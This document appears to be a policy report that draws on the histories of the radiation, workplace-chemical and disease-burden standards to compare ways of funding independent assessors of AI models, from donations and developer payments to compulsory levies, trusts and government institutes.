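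In one of the older studies, Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri, a student of Muller's in Edinburgh, irradiated fruit flies at very different intensities and found that mutations depended on the total dose, however slowly the flies received it. *Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri* (Raman and Jha, 2026) reprints the paper and defends it against Calabrese, who complained of poor temperature control and a change of fly strain midway. Raman works at the university department that Ray-Chaudhuri rebuilt, so the defence is not neutral. But Ray-Chaudhuri presented the results in 1939, 15 years before the Rockefeller board discussed fallout.

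If most of the evidence pointed one way, one would expect the silence that Calabrese found suspicious. The panel did argue about other things. *Of Epistemes and Insects* summarises the account of the geneticist James Crow, who remembered the main dispute as being over how to estimate human harm from mutations. Muller wanted to measure the damage as a loss of evolutionary fitness. Many colleagues thought this was a misleading measure of human welfare, and the report ended up with a compromise.

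Calabrese's better argument is that the Academy assembled people who already agreed. If so, an official can learn very little from their unanimity, as with the five pessimistic teams out of twenty. We could better judge how much the selection mattered if we knew which qualified geneticists doubted the linear model at the time and whether the Academy passed them over.

The dispute over 1956 now has little bearing on whether the linear no-threshold (LNT) model is right. Beyea (2016), in *The linear no-threshold theory*, points out that fruit-fly data stopped being important once mouse data arrived in the 1960s, and that scientists now fit the model to cancers in large groups of people, including about 125,000 atomic-bomb survivors and at least 300,000 radiation workers. Little, Ainsbury and colleagues, in *Response to Calabrese and Selby*, report direct evidence of extra cancers at doses below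 100 milligray, which both sides call low, and little or no evidence of a threshold. They accept that the true relationship may curve somewhat. They also say LNT was never meant to describe biology exactly, and that regulators use it partly out of prudence.

Dozens of radiation scientists signed that letter, and they could be called a monoculture too, since many came from the agencies that apply the model. But the American and Japanese governments paid for the long study of the bomb survivors, and several countries' nuclear industries supplied the workers' records. An error introduced by Rockefeller money in 1956 would have had to persist despite data from governments and companies with quite different interests.

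Calabrese also cites Beyea as arguing that regulators would have adopted LNT without the panel. This seems likely, since in 1965 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which advises governments worldwide, adopted a linear assumption for cancer because it saw "no practical alternative". The foundation may well have caused the change to happen some years earlier, which would be funder influence, though not the kind Calabrese means.

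### Sixty years of second thoughts

Scientists soon corrected part of the panel's advice. In 1958 William Russell, a panel member at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reported that mice could repair some mutations when they received radiation slowly. This contradicted the belief that all such damage was irreversible. A nearly final draft of the panel's 1960 report omitted the finding, but Russell and a colleague complained and had it added.

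Russell was less open about another result. According to Calabrese and Giordano, he found in 1959 that the offspring of heavily irradiated male mice lived as long as other mice, but he did not publish this for some 34 years. The 1960 report stressed that such offspring had shorter lives. Nothing suggests that a funder asked Russell to withhold the finding, but officials did not have this evidence even though he was one of their advisers.

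In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors and most uses of radioactive material, to reconsider LNT, saying the model lacked a "sound scientific basis". *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the commission reconsidered LNT and still found it "the most appropriate model" because nobody had a workable replacement.

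The commission proposed to change how it applies the model. Licensees would no longer have to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" when they are already below the legal limit. The limit for workers would stay at 5 rem a year (the rem is a unit of dose), and a plant could reject further protection as too expensive, with $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable threshold. If new shielding would spare 20 workers 0.1 rem each per year, or 2 person-rem in total, the plant could refuse to spend more than $10,400 a year on it. The proposed rule was written partly to restrain LNT, but it still depends on LNT because this calculation treats 20 small doses as equivalent to one large one, which makes sense only if harm is proportional to dose.

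The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the proposal may be the most significant revision of these rules since 1991. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the proposal had no technical basis and served companies that profit from weaker rules. The commission published the text on 15 July 2026 and gave the public 45 days to comment. FYI, a science policy news service, reported that final rules were due in November. Whatever the proposal's merits, a public agency could compare a 70-year-old assumption with current evidence and decide what to keep.

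### A private list of safe exposures

A list of chemical limits served American workers less well. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private association despite its name. Its early members were government health officials, and academics and industry consultants soon joined them. From 1946 its committee published threshold limit values (TLVs), which are concentrations of a substance in workplace air. The committee believed that at these levels "nearly all workers may be repeatedly exposed without adverse effect" (Roach and Rappaport, 1990, *But They Are Not Thresholds*).

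Before 1971 no federal agency regulated workplace chemical hazards across industry. Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, and the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) needed exposure limits at once. The act let it adopt existing limits without the usual hearings. In 1971 OSHA made binding nearly all of the 1968 list of threshold limit values published by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), covering about 400 substances. It was one of the largest cases of a private standard becoming law. ACGIH had written the list as guidance for professionals, and RAND similarly warned that its security measures were not a compliance regime.

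*Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) examined how the committee had set its limits. ACGIH publishes a justification for each limit, and the 1986 edition covered fewer than 600 substances. For 104 of them, Castleman and Ziem judged that the committee had relied heavily on unpublished information from companies, and for 15 of those it had relied on nothing else. They could find written copies of far less than half of this material. What counted as heavy reliance was a matter of judgement, and they acknowledge that other experts would draw up a slightly different list.

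Some of the missing evidence may never have existed. In its justification for zinc stearate, a powder used in making rubber, the committee wrote that the industry had seen no adverse effects from many years of inhaling the dust, and cited the tyre company B.F. Goodrich. When asked, Goodrich said that it had thrown the correspondence away and that nobody had carried out an organised study of exposed workers.

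Company employees also handled the paperwork on their own employers' products. Minutes from 1972 to 1976 show that Theodore Torkelson of Dow Chemical was responsible for vinyl chloride, chloroform and several Dow pesticides. James Morgan of DuPont did the same for DuPont's products. ACGIH called them consultants and said they did not officially vote. Castleman and Ziem reasonably consider this deceptive, since whoever summarises the evidence for a busy volunteer committee has more influence than one voting member.

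### Vinyl chloride, arsenic and lead

The history of vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, shows this influence. In 1961 Torkelson published animal tests and recommended a limit of 50 parts per million (ppm), a tenth of the 500 then allowed. The committee proposed that figure. In early 1966 its chairman, Herbert Stokinger, met 50 company representatives, who said that in their experience 50 might be too low. The committee then postponed the change at Torkelson's suggestion. In 1971 OSHA made 500 ppm the legal limit. Three years later it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer, and that animals developed the same tumours at 50 ppm.

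| Substance | Limit that became law in 1971 | What happened in the committee | What OSHA did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride | 500 ppm | Put off a cut to 50 ppm after meeting companies in 1966 | Cut to 1 ppm in 1974 |
| Arsenic | 500 micrograms per cubic metre | Raised the limit from 100 in 1948; later cited a smelting company's experience in support | Cut to 10 in 1978 |
| Tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive | 75 micrograms per cubic metre | Voted in April 1968 to raise it to 100, a day or two after hearing from a DuPont employee | Left unchanged |

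The documents show the meetings, the delays and who was responsible for what, but not what the committee would have done without the companies. A German commission that also set limits, originally taken from ACGIH's, provides a rough comparison. In 1971 it cut its limit for dimethyl sulfate, a former war gas, to 0.01 ppm after animal studies. The American committee gave the job to Morgan, whose employer was the only American manufacturer, and in 1977 settled on 0.1 ppm. It had the German evidence and an unpublished DuPont study of 143 workers. But the Germans' own review found that less than a tenth of their limits had enough evidence behind them.

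Roach and Rappaport checked the committee's limits against the studies it had cited. They collected 158 sets of data from those studies that reported both workers' exposure and any ill effects. Where exposure was at or below the limit, most of the studies still found that some people had been affected. The limits corresponded more closely to the exposures in the studies than to the absence of harm. Roach and Rappaport took this to mean that the committee had tended to set limits at levels industry was already achieving.

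Stokinger answered Castleman and Ziem in an article, "Threshold Limit Values: Any Alternative?" In the 1960s there was little alternative, because companies had nearly all the data on exposed workers and no law made them share it. In 1969 Stokinger publicly called the chemical industry's contribution of data "pathetic". The committee's budget was still $30,000 a year in the 1980s, mostly for travel. AI risk assessors also depend on companies for information, although METR has more money than ACGIH's committee ever did.

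Companies could take advantage of that dependence without falsifying data. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a 1966 DuPont memo that called supplying data to the committee particularly important where DuPont "feels that the TLV presently is too low". If companies mainly send data when they think a limit is too strict, the committee will keep hearing reasons to relax its limits.

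### The 1992 ruling

ACGIH kept revising its list, but OSHA had adopted the 1968 edition and needed a new federal rule for each change to its legal limits. OSHA first tried to cut the limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from 10 ppm to 1 ppm in 1977. The Supreme Court overturned the new standard in 1980 because OSHA had not shown that exposure at the old limit posed a significant risk. OSHA gathered more evidence and set the 1 ppm limit in 1987.

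In 1989 OSHA tried to go faster by issuing limits for 428 substances in a single rule. It again relied on ACGIH, so heavily that it left out 42 substances solely because they had no TLV, even though the government's own research institute had recommended limits for them. Industry groups sued over limits they thought too strict, and unions sued over others they thought too weak.

In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. It held that OSHA had to show, for each substance, that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that affected industries could meet the new limit. OSHA went back to the old limits, and most of them are still in force. The ruling is defensible, because a government should have to justify its rules. But nobody had justified the 1971 limits in this way, and even one based on a lost letter could stay in force without the evidence required for a better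 limit.

### Gates money and the burden of disease

The third case involves numbers that bind nobody. Health ministries want to know which diseases do the most damage, and deaths alone are a poor guide, since depression ruins many lives and ends relatively few. In the early 1990s researchers led by Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez developed the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a condition × its severity)

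Severity runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The death at 60 of someone who could have expected to reach 85 counts as 25 DALYs, and ten years with a condition rated 0.2 count as 2. The ratings are partly value judgements. Many poor countries also lack reliable death records, so researchers have to estimate deaths there with statistical models.

Murray later worked at the World Health Organization (WHO), which ranked the world's health systems in 2000. *Metric partnerships*, a history of these estimates, describes how low-scoring countries protested, while other critics saw either a pro-market ideology or a "Marxist stance" in the ranking. WHO has never repeated it. In 2007 Murray founded the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington with $105 million from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. The foundation gave IHME another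 $279 million in 2017.

IHME's figures now appear in health plans and research papers worldwide, and WHO's estimates draw on them. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, a critique from June 2026, objects to what it calls a "structural circularity", in which the Gates Foundation pays for the estimates, then uses evidence of this kind to choose its grants and judge the programmes it has funded. The article does not oppose careful measurement, but argues that institutions with more varied funding and democratic oversight should do it.

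Murray's defence is that public funders also influence research. *Why They Are Different*, a comparison of WHO's and IHME's estimates, cites an interview in which he said that WHO's research had lost its fairness because of pressure from member states. He had an institute to promote, but the row over the rankings supports him. A government that dislikes its score can put pressure on WHO, which it helps fund, much as a company can put pressure on the auditor it pays.

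The Gates Foundation's grants to IHME and its use of IHME's estimates are on record. The claim that the foundation's priorities have changed any estimate is an inference, and malaria shows how hard it would be to confirm. In 2012 IHME estimated that malaria killed 1.24 million people in 2010, almost twice WHO's figure of 655,000. The gap came largely from deaths among adults, which IHME's methods counted in much greater numbers than WHO's, and specialists could argue about those methods openly. A suspicious reader might attribute the higher figure to the foundation's influence because malaria is one of its main priorities. IHME's later estimates were lower.

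The argument was possible because WHO had its own estimates. Mathers (2020), in *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*, describes how WHO kept producing estimates of deaths by cause that were consistent with those of other UN agencies. WHO's estimates have become less independent of IHME's. WHO takes some of its inputs from IHME, and in 2018 the two agreed to work together more closely. If IHME overestimates the burden of a disease and WHO uses that figure, a minister who checks one source against the other won't detect the error.

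### Standards that outlive their evidence

The health estimates have been the easiest for officials to correct, because IHME replaces them every few years and a ministry can switch to different figures without changing any law. Radiation rules change more slowly, through public rulemaking, but the commission could test the old assumption against decades of human data from other sources. Workplace limits have been the hardest to correct. The ACGIH committee's numbers got the strongest legal protection of the three, even though the committee had the weakest evidence.

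The source of the money explains little of what happened in these cases. Foundation money paid for both the radiation study and the health estimates, while the chemical limits came from an association that had little money. Bad chemical limits stayed in force because OSHA could adopt them all at once but had to replace them one by one.

The same could easily happen with AI laws. The Illinois act still relies on the 2023 threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. Unlike a chemical's toxicity, which has not changed since 1968, the computing power needed to build a dangerous model can decrease. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models will fall below the threshold until the legislature changes it.

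Congress's remedy for toys was to let new editions of a standard take effect automatically unless an agency objects. Under that rule, OSHA would have adopted the committee's later mistakes along with its improvements. The limit for tetraethyl lead would have gone up because of what seems to have been a phone call from a DuPont employee. The committee's limit for vinyl chloride was still 200 ppm in 1974, when OSHA set its own limit of 1 ppm.

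## Comparing ways to pay for assessment

The source of funding explained little about radiation limits or workplace chemicals, but it seems to have mattered a great deal in Gujarat, where auditors reported far more honestly after a reform stopped plants from choosing and paying them. AI risk assessors could be paid in at least five ways. Donors can make gifts, or the assessed developer can pay. A law can impose a levy on developers and have a separate body allocate the money. Government and industry can share the cost, or a government can employ assessors in its own institute.

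| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who can stop the money | Who sets the questions | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | The donor | The donor | The donor and the assessor | A few donors dominate, and some may own AI shares |
| Developer-pays | The developer | The developer | The developer, above any legal minimum | Inflated bond ratings; Enron's audits |
| Compulsory levy | A separate body | The legislature, or officials who approve the budget | The legislature and the separate body | Leaks from an audit regulator; restricted spending on drug safety |
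| Joint public and industry funding | An independent committee | Either sponsor, for its own share | The committee, within a remit the sponsors accept | Slow results |
| Government institute | The government | Ministers and the legislature | Ministers and officials | Changes of mission; loss of staff |

None of these ways to pay for assessment guarantees access to a developer's models. METR is funded by donations, so Anthropic could not cut METR's income in November, but METR still had to let Anthropic redact non-public information.

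Donors can give quickly because they don't need a law or a committee, and their gifts paid for most of the early work on AI risk. But *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" for a larger field. Developers have more money than donors, and one has started to fund assessments.

### Anthropic hires Accenture

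On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will attack the models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for AI model evaluation. Spread evenly, Anthropic's $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, about 24 times what METR spent in 2024. Accenture's shares rose 7 percent in extended trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), so investors apparently expect evaluation to be profitable.

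Anthropic concedes that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, but said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Anthropic could set up a pool without a law by putting its $200 million a year into a trust and letting somebody else pick the assessors, though its rivals might then leave it to pay for everything.

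Accenture and Anthropic also had commercial ties before the evaluation deal. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, built around the Claude models, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients adopt the product it is evaluating, and a damning report could cost it sales.

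American rules forbid financial auditors from having this kind of relationship with a company they audit. In 2004 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, barred Ernst & Young from taking on new listed audit clients for six months. The firm had audited the software company PeopleSoft while running a profitable business installing PeopleSoft's products.

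Accenture's size is an advantage. Its yearly revenue is around $70 billion, so even if all of Anthropic's $200 million a year went to Accenture, losing it would cut the firm's revenue by only about 0.3 percent, while a small nonprofit that lost its main client might have to close. But the people at Faculty depend on this work much more than Accenture as a whole does, and Accenture is putting $1 billion of its own money into a service that only a few developers can buy.

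Accenture could plausibly meet Anthropic's criteria on equity and dependence and still have a commercial reason to assess Anthropic leniently. Adding a condition that evaluators must not sell services built on the developer's product would rule Accenture out.

People who sell assessments disagree about how much the payer matters. Rumman Chowdhury runs Humane Intelligence PBC, a start-up that builds tools for evaluating AI. In Fathom's interview collection *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Chowdhury calls pure independence "nearly impossible" while the field is so undeveloped. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, expects that payments from clients will always create a "perception of loss of impartiality", but would keep them and have accreditors check the auditors, roughly as the United States did with accounting after 2002.

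### What levies have paid for

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books. Koivula and Tlaie recount that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects auditors. Listed companies and brokers have to pay for it, and Kalkar and colleagues note that companies that refuse face legal action. The SEC approves the board's budget.

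No single company can cut off the board's funding. But the levy pays only for inspecting auditors, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors. An audit firm that wants to keep a client still has the same motive to be lenient, although it now has to worry about inspectors too. Brundage and colleagues, who want a similar body for AI, seem to recognise this limit, since they also call for standard terms of engagement that would stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

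The levy has not protected the board from other kinds of influence. In 2019 KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, paid a $50 million penalty, partly because it had used people hired from the board to find out which of its audits the board planned to inspect. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped the provision. A levy can free assessors from worrying about any one company, but legislators can still end the levy.

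Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992 for reviewing the results of their trials. A company cannot choose who reviews its drug or hire another regulator if it dislikes the FDA's decision. The problems have been with the terms attached to the money. Until 2002 the FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing new drugs, not on monitoring drugs already on sale. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals, including review deadlines, with the industry. This gives companies a collective say in how quickly the FDA reviews their drugs.

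An AI levy could easily repeat the first mistake by paying only for tests before release. Assessors might then have almost no money to find out what happens once millions of people use a model.

### Meta's trust and the carmakers' institute

Meta used a trust to fund its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the trust initially received $130 million to cover six years, or about $22 million a year. Meta cannot take the money back. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the agreement of trustees who serve fixed terms. A board member who rules against Meta is therefore better protected than a METR employee inside Anthropic, whose access Anthropic can end.

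This protection weakens as the money runs out. In the first year members can ignore Meta's wishes, but by the sixth they need Meta to add money to the trust, as it did in May 2026. Meta could reduce the problem by adding a year's funding every year, so that the board always had enough for five or six years.

Meta also limits what the board can decide. The board's rulings on particular posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. When Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, the board could only comment afterwards. An AI developer could likewise set up a generously funded, fully independent assessor but give it only minor questions to decide.

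The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, independently of the sponsors and of each other. After the industry attacked two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, the institute had the data analysed again. The reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed the original findings. Carmakers did not want this result, but it was harder for them to dismiss because they had helped to pay for the work.

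That answer came three years after the EPA used the studies to set its limits. Three years is a long time in AI; METR thought its conclusions about rogue agents might be outdated within months.

Joint funding also works best when the sponsors want different things, as the EPA and the carmakers often did. The Trump administration and the large AI developers both have reasons to prefer light regulation and American success, so an institute they funded together might come under similar pressure from both. A better pair of sponsors might be developers and the insurers who would have to pay for AI accidents. Insurers lose money if an assessor underestimates the danger, though they could charge higher premiums if the assessor exaggerates it.

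### What ministers can change

Governments fund the British AI Security Institute and the American CAISI, so neither depends on developers' fees or donors. A developer that dislikes their findings can stop cooperating but cannot cut their funding. Ministers and legislators control both institutes' budgets and can redirect their work.

When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics accuse AI safety donors of neglecting biased software, but an elected government made much the same choice with taxpayers' money. Voters can remove a government whose priorities they dislike, which they can't do to a foundation. Still, the British decision is a reason to doubt that public funding would broaden the range of risks assessors study.

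A government can also have a stake in the results. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were behind American ones in performance and security. The finding may well have been right, but CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. Readers would have more confidence in the comparison if an assessor from a third country had repeated it.

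Low government pay is another weakness when donor-funded groups such as Resolution can hire away senior staff. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the body overseeing private assessors from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps, possibly by keeping it outside government. An outside body would find hiring easier, but voters would have less control over it.

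### Two plans for a pooled fund

In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund that developers would join voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. Each large developer would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. This meant about $10 million for a company then spending $19 billion and $50 million for one spending $100 billion. Philanthropists could also contribute.

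An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor and which methods they may use, then choose and pay the assessors. An assessor would have to stop assessing the same developer after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

Under this plan a developer no longer picks its own assessor, but it can leave the fund. If one company provided half the money, an assessor might reasonably worry that a harsh report would drive that company out and shrink next year's budget. The formula also ties the fund's income to developers' capital spending. If that spending fell by 40 percent in a downturn, assessors would lose 40 percent of their money, perhaps just when developers were also tempted to save on safety.

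Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. Their plan, published in November 2026, is for the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that some states have begun to designate. It would work as follows:

1. A law requires developers to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on the expected work, such as how many model families a company has and how complex the assessment is, with a sliding scale for smaller firms. Companies that use other developers' AI would contribute later.
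2. An oversight body decides which assessors qualify. A separately governed fund administrator collects the money, and a publicly accountable body approves its budget and fees.
3. The administrator divides the money among five accounts: assessments, a protected reserve, shared methods and new entrants, public reporting, and administration.
4. Qualified assessors bid for each job with a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms first checks whether each plan is good enough, and only then compares prices. If several assessors qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
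5. The developer may object that an assessor has a documented conflict of interest or lacks qualifications, but it may not choose a different one.
6. The administrator pays when the assessor reaches agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence. It does not see the findings, and an assessor earns the same whether it finds many failures or none.
7. If someone disputes the findings, a panel of other assessors examines them. The reserve pays for this, and neither the companies nor the original assessor can veto it.

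This would remove much more of a developer's influence than the American system for auditing accounts does, because the fund would pay for the assessments as well as their supervision. An arbitration authority would also make binding decisions when a developer refused to hand over information. "Insufficient evidence" would count as a valid finding, so a company could not pass by withholding it.

The committee in the fourth step would still have a lot of power because it would judge which proposal is best, whereas Gujarat's reformers assigned auditors at random. If its members find certain methods more convincing, assessors who use those methods will win more contracts, gain experience and become even stronger candidates. The public agency in Holman and Bruner's model made bias worse in a similar way. Rotation would help, but it would include only the assessors that the committee considers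 good enough.

Several people behind these plans stand to benefit from them. Alejandro Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which could apply to the AI Assessment Fund. Uma Kalkar and Chowdhury work at Humane Intelligence. Their two co-authors on the later plan are affiliated with Civitaas Insights and organise the kind of testing programme that the account for shared methods might support. Brundage and colleagues have similar ties. People who do this work are the most likely to understand what it needs, and their plans would restrict assessors as well as pay them. But assessors can be expected to favour more spending on assessment, so legislators should get an outside estimate of how much is enough.

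### $60 million from one donor or six developers

Suppose an assessor has a budget of $60 million a year, about seven times what METR spent in 2024. In one version, a single donor provides all of it. In the other, a law requires six developers to pay 0.04 percent of their revenue, which totals a hypothetical $150 billion a year.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Levy | Levy if A leaves and the rate rises |
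|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $24 million | None |
| B | $40 billion | $16 million | $26.7 million |
| C | $25 billion | $10 million | $16.7 million |
| D | $15 billion | $6 million | $10 million |
| E | $7.5 billion | $3 million | $5 million |
| F | $2.5 billion | $1 million | $1.7 million |

If the donor leaves, the assessor loses all its funding. With reserves like METR's at the end of 2024, it could continue for about eight months. If developer F leaves, perhaps because it goes bankrupt, the assessor loses $1 million, or less than 2 percent of its funding. If developer A leaves, the assessor loses $24 million, or 40 percent, and would have to make heavy layoffs unless the law raised the rate for the other developers to about 0.067 percent.

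If each payer has a 10 percent chance of leaving in a given year, the expected loss is $6 million with either one donor or six developers paying a levy. The donor version has a 10 percent chance of ruin. The levy version has a 47 percent chance that at least one developer leaves, but only a one in a million chance that all six do, if they leave independently of one another. That last figure greatly understates the risk of ruin, because a legislature could repeal the levy and remove all six payers on the same day. If the chance of repeal is 3 percent each year, repeal is the assessor's main risk of ruin.

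Whether A can choose to leave also matters. In a voluntary fund, A could threaten to withdraw its $24 million after a harsh report. If it did withdraw, the other five developers would have to pay two-thirds more and might leave too. Under a compulsory levy, A owes the same $24 million however harsh the report is. It could still lobby for repeal, and the other developers would have a reason to help.

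The levy changes much less about what the assessor studies. The donor might want $50 million spent on weapons and runaway agents and $10 million on everything else. Under the levy, a committee of five would decide, and any three members who shared the donor's outlook could choose the same split. This is quite likely if the government recruits the committee from the small group of people who already work on AI risk. The legislature might also decide this in advance. If it used the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk, the committee could not spend the money on biased hiring software even if all five members wanted to.

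The same applies to the choice of teams. If the committee gave $12 million each to the five most pessimistic of the 20 honest teams, the distortion would be the same as if a worried donor had funded them.

### What the polls say about independent assessors

Supporters of IVOs often cite public opinion. Fathom, the nonprofit behind California's law on IVOs, published a survey in 2025 in which 70 percent of Americans called them "an important first step" in governing AI safety. In the same survey, 56 percent said they would trust "independent subject matter experts" to develop rules for AI. Kalkar and colleagues, who report these figures, give neither the sample size nor the full questions. The quoted phrases are favourable, since few people would object to a first step or to an independent expert.

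Respondents to a 2026 survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones gave more conditional support. They found IVOs useful mainly where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was too weak. They thought that combining IVOs with other checks would catch real harms at least as well as IVOs alone, and they rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. Kalkar and colleagues do not report how many people took part, how the researchers found them or who commissioned the work, so the results could represent the views of the public or of a few dozen specialists.

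Quinnipiac University doesn't promote IVOs, so its poll is better evidence that people want outside checks. It found that 86 percent of Americans favoured compulsory "independent safety standards" for AI developers, even if this slowed AI development. But none of the results Kalkar and colleagues cite shows which payers the public would accept. A pollster could describe the same critical report on an AI model to several groups, tell each group a different payer had funded it, and ask how much they believed it. Repeating this with a reassuring report would show whether people distrust a payer in general or only when the findings suit that payer.

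### Which influences remain

The five arrangements can also be compared by the ways in which a payer might bend an assessment.

| Arrangement | Direct pressure | Fear of losing income | Payer's shares in AI companies | Friendship and shared beliefs | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | Possible from the donor | High with one donor | A problem if the donor owns any | Remain | By the donor |
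| Developer-pays | Possible from the developer | High | The payer is the company itself | Remain | By the developer |
| Compulsory levy | Much harder for a developer | Low for any one report | Removed if committee members own none | Remain | By the committee |
| Joint funding | Harder if the sponsors disagree | Moderate | Industry's stake remains | Remain | By the committee |
| Government institute | Possible from ministers | Depends on politics | Removed if officials own none | Remain | By ministers and officials |

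A compulsory levy protects best against pressure, fear and the influence of shareholdings, provided the law also keeps developers from choosing their assessors. Having developers pay assessors directly protects least. Gifts fall in between, and a donor could improve them cheaply by promising money several years ahead, giving up any right to see drafts and disclosing its shares in AI companies publicly.

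Changing who pays assessors does not address the friendships and beliefs they share with people at AI companies. METR's staff would still know the same people at Anthropic if a levy paid their salaries. Rotating assessors, hiring people from outside the field, and paying a second team with different assumptions to look at the same evidence would help more.

Under any funding system, somebody has to decide which assessors get the money. The danger is greatest when only one body decides, so a government that introduces a levy should not drive out donations. Suppose a committee spends $50 million on the methods it trusts, and donors give $10 million to capable teams that the committee turned down. Officials would then hear from some of the people the committee considered wrong, as long as the law gave those teams access to the same evidence as the teams the committee funded.
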